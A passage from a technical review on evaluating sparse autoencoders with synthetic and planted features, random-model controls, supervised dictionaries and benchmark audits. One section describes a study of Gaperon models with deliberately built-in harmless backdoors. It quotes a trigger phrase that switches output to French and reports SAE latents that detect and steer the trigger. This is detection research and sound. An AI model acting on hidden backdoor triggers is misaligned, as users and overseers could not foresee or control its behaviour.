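In the control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so the same word never had the same embedding twice, and the scores fell almost to chance. SAEs therefore don't produce interpretable latents from any data whatsoever. A random transformer still preserves information about which token it received, and a latent that fires on one particular word is easy to describe.

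Heap and colleagues use a short calculation to show how this structure can survive random weights. If an input is x = Dz + ε, with sparse strengths z and feature directions in the columns of D, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions change, but the same features fire on the same samples. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, small random networks with a nonlinear step seemed to preserve sparse structure and perhaps add more, but the researchers leave open which effect explains their main result.

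The heavy-tailed distribution of firing rates that a generator is fitted to might reflect only the text. SAE latents of random transformers tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens, so their firing rates should roughly follow word frequencies, which have the same long tail. Measuring each statistic on a randomised copy of the model as well would be a useful check. If the two values agree, the statistic is not evidence about learned features.

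Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained from random transformers, the spread of each latent's activation over different tokens. This spread grew with depth in trained models but not in random ones, which suggests that features in trained models become more abstract with depth. A planted-feature generator has no tokens, so it can't match this statistic.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* later found that some scores pass this kind of check on CLIP, a model that represents images and text. Scores that compared latents with human labels fell sharply when trained SAEs were replaced with an untrained one or with random activations. One published score hardly changed with either replacement, and another was higher for the untrained SAE. Labels are therefore a better basis for fitting a generator, at least for the concepts that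 people have labelled.

### Statistics that need no SAE

A generator can avoid circularity by matching properties of the activations themselves. In SynthSAEBench-16k, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched only the length of the activations, and acknowledge that they don't know how to set the rest.

Many combinations of feature count and magnitude give the same average length, and more than one can also match the spread of lengths. The benchmark's lengths have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5. A generator with an average of eight active features, all independent and with magnitude 10, would give about the same values.

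The covariance of the activations seems more demanding, because it describes how much they vary in every direction. But any generator can match it exactly, provided its activations vary in every dimension. If its covariance is S and the real model's is C, multiplying every activation by the matrix

C^(1/2) S^(−1/2)

gives it covariance C. This changes the directions and effective magnitudes of the planted features, but not how many there are, how often they fire or which ones fire together. A Gaussian distribution can also have covariance C, and it contains no sparse features at all.

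Language models respond differently to such Gaussian points than to real activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, passed both through blocks of layers in several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Real activations usually grew moderately in length, while the Gaussian ones tended to shrink at many layers. At the best layer, growth alone gave an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. (AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random real activation above a random synthetic one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

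The result depends on which response the experimenter measures. Finlayson and colleagues also measured how fast the output changes as an activation rotates. The speed at a single activation didn't distinguish real activations from synthetic ones. But along a path between two activations, the speed usually rose to a peak if both were real but not if both were synthetic. A generator that passes one test could easily fail another, as the structured recipe did on GPT-2.

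Another statistic is the curve of reconstruction error against dictionary width. Measuring it requires training SAEs, but it doesn't treat their latents as features, and the experimenter can train the same SAEs on real and synthetic data. On GPT-2, error falls roughly as the number of latents to the power −0.26. It falls far more slowly on plain Gaussian data, so the curve can rule out that kind of data.

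Still, at least two kinds of generator would produce that exponent. In the first, each feature needs a single latent, and the variance a feature contributes falls with its rank r as r^−1.26. An SAE with N latents then misses features that contribute an error proportional to N^−0.26. In the second, a fixed number of features each occupy several dimensions, and the error on each falls as n^−0.26 when n latents cover it. With more latents, the SAE finds rarer features in the first case and represents the same features more finely in the second.

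A generator could even learn the whole distribution. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained directly on activations. A network learns to remove Gaussian noise that has been mixed into real activations, and it can then turn pure noise into new activations step by step. The method uses no SAE, but it also plants no features, so an experimenter can't use these activations to score recovery. Even a perfect copy of the distribution wouldn't determine which features produced it, because the two answer keys in the absorption example fit the same activations.

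### Measuring the bias on a known generator

Researchers could also keep the SAE statistics and correct them. They would build a generator with known settings, train an SAE on its activations, estimate the settings from the latents, and compare the estimates with the true settings.

SynthSAEBench-16k has 16,384 true features, which fire on 0.21% of samples on average. In an SAE with the recommended 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25, the average latent fires on 0.61%. A generator fitted to that SAE would therefore have a quarter as many features, firing about three times as often on average. This comparison doesn't require training an SAE, but measuring the bias in correlations, angles and hierarchy would.

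The same procedure can help choose settings for a real model. The experimenter adjusts the generator until an SAE trained on its data gives the same numbers as an SAE of the same width, L0 and design trained on the language model. Both sets of numbers then contain the SAE's bias. This is much better than copying the SAE's numbers directly into the generator, but it can only rule out settings that give the wrong numbers. The original and fitted generators in the absorption example would both pass, because they produce identical data and an SAE can't give different results on it.

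No published study seems to have run this loop to estimate a generator's settings. Some studies have used a known generator to check a conclusion drawn from real activations. *SharedSAE* (2026), which learns one dictionary for several language models, planted 512 concepts in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions. The shared dictionary recovered the concepts better than separate SAEs did, with the largest gain in the narrowest model. This result supports the method on that generator but doesn't show whether the generator resembles a language model.

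Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported results over a range of settings, which avoids having to find the right ones. But the range has to include the real model's settings, and that is hard to ensure when nobody knows them.

SAE statistics may be more useful for choosing a range for a generator's parameters than a single value. An experimenter could measure the statistics on SAEs of several widths, L0s and designs, and treat the spread as the minimum uncertainty. Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs would be a good pair to compare, because Matryoshka SAEs absorb less but hedge more. The true value could still lie outside the spread if all the SAEs share a fault.

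### Testing directions instead of samples

No test on samples can separate two generators that produce identical activations, but a test on individual directions might. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed early-layer activations along one direction, along another, and along mixtures of the two, and recorded how large a push it took to change a later layer by a set amount. They modelled the effect of a push v as depending on

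Σᵢ wᵢ|vᵢ|^p

where vᵢ is the part of the push along direction i and wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to that direction. If p is 2 and two perpendicular directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture works as well as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large.

For directions calculated from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", p was about 2.3. It was smaller but still above 2 for SAE decoder directions, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the test directions away from them. The intermediate value for SAE decoder directions is consistent with their being only partly right, though other explanations are possible.

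In the absorption example, this test could help decide whether the latent along P + C represents a feature or a mixture. If the model's features are P and C, a push along P + C should have to be larger than a push along either one to have the same effect. With p = 2.3, the difference is only about 5%, so it would be hard to detect, and unequal sensitivities could hide it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only the 33 most active latents of one SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Such latents may well be dense, so the result may not hold for the sparser latents that most generators try to imitate.

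## Known directions planted in real language-model activations

Instead of imitating a language model's activations, an experimenter can collect real ones and add a known feature to them:

x′ = x + z·c·v

Here x is a real activation and v is a unit vector that the experimenter chooses. The indicator z is 1 on samples where the planted feature fires and 0 elsewhere, and c is the feature's magnitude. The experimenter trains an SAE on x′, then checks whether any latent points along v and fires when z is 1. The background keeps its real frequencies, geometry, dense directions and any other structure in the activations. The experimenter doesn't have to measure these with an SAE first, which avoids most of the circularity of fitted generators.

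The test needs a control SAE trained on x alone, because a latent may point near v even if v was never planted. Among 16,384 random latents in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.08, but real latents aren't random, so one could be closer. Matching latents to the planted feature by when they fire also needs a baseline. In tests on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that even random activations matched human labels better when the dictionary was larger, since more latents give more chances of a lucky match.

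### Choosing the direction

A random v, the usual choice in synthetic generators, can make this test too easy, because an encoder can read the planted feature mainly from the part of v that lies where the background varies least. If C is the background's covariance matrix, the best linear reading of the feature has an error with standard deviation

1/√(vᵀC⁻¹v)

Suppose the background has 1,000 dimensions, of which 100 have a variance of 9.1 and 900 have a variance of 0.1. The planted feature has magnitude 2 and fires on 1% of tokens, and a latent fires when its reading exceeds 1. Treating the background as Gaussian gives:

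| Direction v | Background variance along v | Error of the best reading | False alarms per correct detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the 900 low-variance dimensions | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Drawn from the background's covariance | 8.3 | 1.0 | 19 |
| Within the 100 high-variance dimensions | 9.1 | 3.0 | 58 |

The planted feature adds the same variance in every row, so learning it would improve an SAE's reconstruction by roughly the same amount. Yet a latent could detect the feature almost perfectly if its direction were random, and would be nearly useless as a detector if the direction were drawn from the covariance. An experimenter who tried only random directions could easily overestimate how well the SAE finds the model's own features.

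The variance along v predicts difficulty poorly. The variance is ten times as high along the random direction as along the low-variance one, but the error is almost the same because the encoder can tilt away from the 100 noisy dimensions.

In a real model, the size of this advantage depends mostly on the directions with the least variance. If the variance of Gemma-2-2B's activations fell with rank r as r^-0.47 at every rank, the rate that Li and colleagues found for SAE decoder directions, the error for a random v would be only about 11% smaller than for a v drawn from the covariance. If the variance fell as 1/r, the error for a random v would be half that for a v drawn from the covariance.

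Drawing v from the covariance can also make repeated tests plant nearly the same feature. In GPT-2 small, a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance, so a typical draw would have a cosine of about 0.97 with that direction.

Another option is to borrow a decoder direction from an existing SAE. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) does this in a different setting, a test of whether suppressing chosen latents stops a model from revealing personal information. The researchers worried that random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the region where activations lie, so they added a control that pushes activations along the directions of 20 other latents from the same SAE.

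A borrowed direction is less suitable for a recovery test because the background probably already contains a signal along it. One solution would be to express the direction in the activations' principal axes and randomly flip the sign of each component. The variance along the new direction and the reading error are the same as for the original, but the two directions are nearly perpendicular if the original extends along many axes.

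### Choosing when it fires, and how strongly

The simplest rule is to let z fire at random, independently of the text. The planted feature then has no correlation with any real feature and no parent, so the test can't produce hedging or absorption. Success would show that an SAE can find an unrelated feature against a realistic background.

Tying z to a token makes the test harder but can make v an invalid ground truth. Suppose the planted feature fires on every occurrence of "bank", and the model already has a "bank" feature with the same magnitude in a perpendicular direction. Because the two always fire together, the data can't separate them. The natural latent points halfway between them, so its cosine of 0.71 to v isn't an SAE error. If the planted feature instead fires on a random half of the occurrences, the data distinguish the two features, and a latent with a cosine of 0.71 to v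 is evidence of absorption.

A topic rule can reveal hedging. Suppose v fires on 20% of the tokens in recipes and never elsewhere, and the model has a feature of the same magnitude that fires on all recipe tokens. If the SAE has no latent for v, the two-feature calculation predicts that the recipe latent will contain 0.2 of v. The experimenter can measure this directly because v is known, whereas Chanin and colleagues had to infer hedging on Gemma-2-2B by adding latents and seeing how the old ones changed.

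The right magnitude for a planted feature depends on how often it fires. If an SAE with 16,384 latents explains 75% of the variance of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the average latent explains about 0.005% of the total variance. To match that, a planted feature that fires on 1% of tokens would need a magnitude about three times the background's average standard deviation per dimension. A feature that fires on 0.01% of tokens would need a magnitude about 32 times that standard deviation, which is two-thirds of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. An SAE may therefore fail to learn a rare feature planted at a modest strength simply because the feature contributes so little variance.

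It makes sense to try a range of magnitudes and report the weakest feature the SAE can find. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which isn't about SAEs, calibrates a statistical test this way. The researchers added a known signal to real measurements and found that the test detected it reliably at one standard deviation but not at half a standard deviation, so they make no claim about weaker signals.

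### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have added a known direction to stored language-model activations, trained an SAE on the result and measured how well the SAE recovered that direction. Researchers who need known features usually switch to fully synthetic data. *SharedSAE* does this, although it otherwise uses real activations.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* describes the reverse hybrid, with realistic directions and synthetic firing. The researchers took decoder directions from an SAE for Gemma-3-270M, a small model with 640 dimensions, and used them as true features that each fired independently on 20% of samples. But they kept only directions whose pairwise cosines were below 0.2. This removes any tight clusters, which are among the main ways real geometry might differ from random geometry. They measured whether an SAE's latents for a combination of inputs agree with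 its latents for the separate inputs, not whether the SAE recovers the directions.

The basic experiment would take little compute, because it needs only stored activations and ordinary SAE training. An experimenter could also plant many directions at once. A hundred features that each fire on 1% of tokens add an average of one active feature per token, so they would barely affect the L0 the SAE needs.

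The main limitation of planting a direction is that the model doesn't use it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) added a random vector to GPT-2-XL's activations as the model generated text, with no obvious change in the kind of text it produced. A larger random vector caused a noticeable shift, but the text stayed about as coherent as before.

This makes no difference to a standard SAE, which trains on the activations alone, but it does affect what finding v shows. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* predicts that if a model were trained on text without Wikipedia, an SAE trained on its activations for Wikipedia articles would still find Wikipedia features, even if the model has no use for them. An SAE that finds v has certainly found a feature the model doesn't use. This shows that the SAE can detect structure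 in the activations, but not that its other latents correspond to anything the model uses.

Those other latents also remain unchecked, because the features in the background are unknown. Recovery of planted features would be a good estimate of recovery in general only if the planted features resembled the model's own in frequency, strength and geometry.

### Training a known feature into the model

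Fine-tuning or pretraining can give a model a feature that it uses. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers built in harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase makes it continue in German.

They trained SAEs on text in which triggered examples made up 0%, about 0.02%, or 1% of the data. They then looked for latents that fired on the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary text or translation requests. The table shows the highest F1 any latent reached in the 8-billion-parameter model. The 0.02% and 1% columns cover JumpReLU SAEs.

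| Trigger | Layer | No triggered text | 0.02% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| French | 26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| German | 15 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| German | 26 | Not reported | 0.27 | 0.74 |

More triggered text clearly helped, particularly at layer 26. The best scores overstate how well the SAEs trained on 0.02% triggered text typically did. For the French trigger at layer 15, their median score across training runs was 0.32, compared with 1.00 for the SAEs trained on 1%.

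The column without triggered text is a control. At layer 15, SAEs trained without the trigger still had latents that detected it well. These latents may respond to unusual Latin words or to an upcoming change of language, so a high F1 doesn't show that an SAE has learned a separate feature for the trigger.

Antoun and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. In the strongest French run, zeroing the selected latents reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding one latent's direction to clean English prompts produced French 89% of the time. A latent trained on the outputs of attention layers detected the trigger perfectly, but adding or removing it had almost no effect.

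That strongest SAE had an L0 of 1, so it represented each activation with a single latent. This is close to clustering, so its success is little evidence of how well SAEs with dozens of active latents work.

Behaviour isn't a reliable sign of recovery either. Adding German trigger latents almost never produced German, but adding a latent from an SAE trained without triggered text produced German 93% of the time. That latent probably represents German in general. The experimenters know when the trigger is present and what it makes the model do, but not which direction represents it, so they can't calculate the cosine between a latent and the true feature.

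*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests crosscoders, which learn a shared dictionary for an original model and its fine-tuned version, on ten models fine-tuned to have known behaviours. A latent counted as relevant if its strongest activations and its effect on the model's output matched the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent for all ten models, compared with six for DSF, and five and four for two BatchTopK crosscoders. Crosscoders also have information that an ordinary SAE doesn't, because they compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

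### Supervised dictionaries as a reference

When researchers already understand how a model performs a task, they can estimate the relevant directions without planting anything. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the attention heads involved and found that three attributes matter: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first.

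For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations over prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. The direction for "the next name is Mary", for example, is

u = E[activation | next name is Mary] − E[activation]

Adding the three directions for a prompt to the overall average activation approximately reconstructs the prompt's activation. The researchers tested these dictionaries by checking whether the model could still do the task using only the reconstructions, how much performance it lost when they removed the reconstructions from its activations, and whether swapping one direction for another changed only the intended attribute.

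*SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, a post about the project, calls such a dictionary a "skyline" because it shows roughly how well a sparse dictionary can do on the task. Makelov and colleagues report that Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could edit the attributes about as well as the supervised dictionary. They also noticed that SAEs tended to learn features with larger magnitudes and to split single concepts into many latents. The tendency to learn larger features fits the finding from small generators that variance, rather than frequency, determines which features an SAE learns.

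A supervised dictionary is an imperfect reference because it includes only attributes that the researchers thought of and gives each one the same strength on every prompt. Also, if attribute B is more common when attribute A is present, the average for A contains some of B, in the same proportion as a hedged latent does. Template sentences largely avoid this mixing because experimenters can choose the names independently, but natural text wouldn't.

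### Auditing the benchmarks

Most comparisons of SAEs on language models use benchmark scores that are supposed to stand in for recovery, rather than planted or supervised directions. Chanin audited six of these scores, partly by checking them against "synthetic SAEs", his term for ordinary SAEs trained on synthetic activations. He trained 35 of them on activations from SynthSAEBench-16k, covering five designs at seven values of L0, and built an artificial version of each benchmark task from the planted features.

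The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC. For text classification, the classifier can use 1, 4 or 16 latents in the three settings. For the other two scores, the test deletes 10, 100 or 500 latents.

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with a few latents | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
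| Targeted Probe Perturbation, rare features | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal both failed. The first trains a classifier for each of several related classes, deletes the latents that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more that classifier's performance drops than the others'. At its usual setting of ten latents, its score did not correlate with MCC for the 4,096 most common features, which the SAEs had enough latents to represent. It correlated more strongly with MCC for the rarer features, which the SAEs were not expected to represent and for which a good score should have shown no correlation. Spurious Correlation Removal, also at its usual setting, ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

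On Gemma-2-2B, the Targeted Probe Perturbation score with 500 latents deleted fell as the SAEs trained for longer, as did the Spurious Correlation Removal score. These failures don't depend on whether SynthSAEBench is realistic.

Classification accuracy correlated best with MCC, but the correlations may overstate its value. Each design appears at seven values of L0, so a score could track MCC across those values without distinguishing two designs at the same L0. In the easiest version of the task, detecting a single common feature with 16 latents, almost every SAE also had accuracy above 0.99, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

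Chanin couldn't check automated interpretability or RAVEL in this way, because automated interpretability needs text and RAVEL needs a language model to intervene on. Planting a direction in real activations would make it possible to check automated interpretability. If the planted feature fires only on tokens in recipes, the experimenter knows how any latent that recovers it should be described, and can see whether the automated method produces that description and scores it highly. Checking RAVEL would still require a feature that the model uses, so the experimenter would have to train one into the model.
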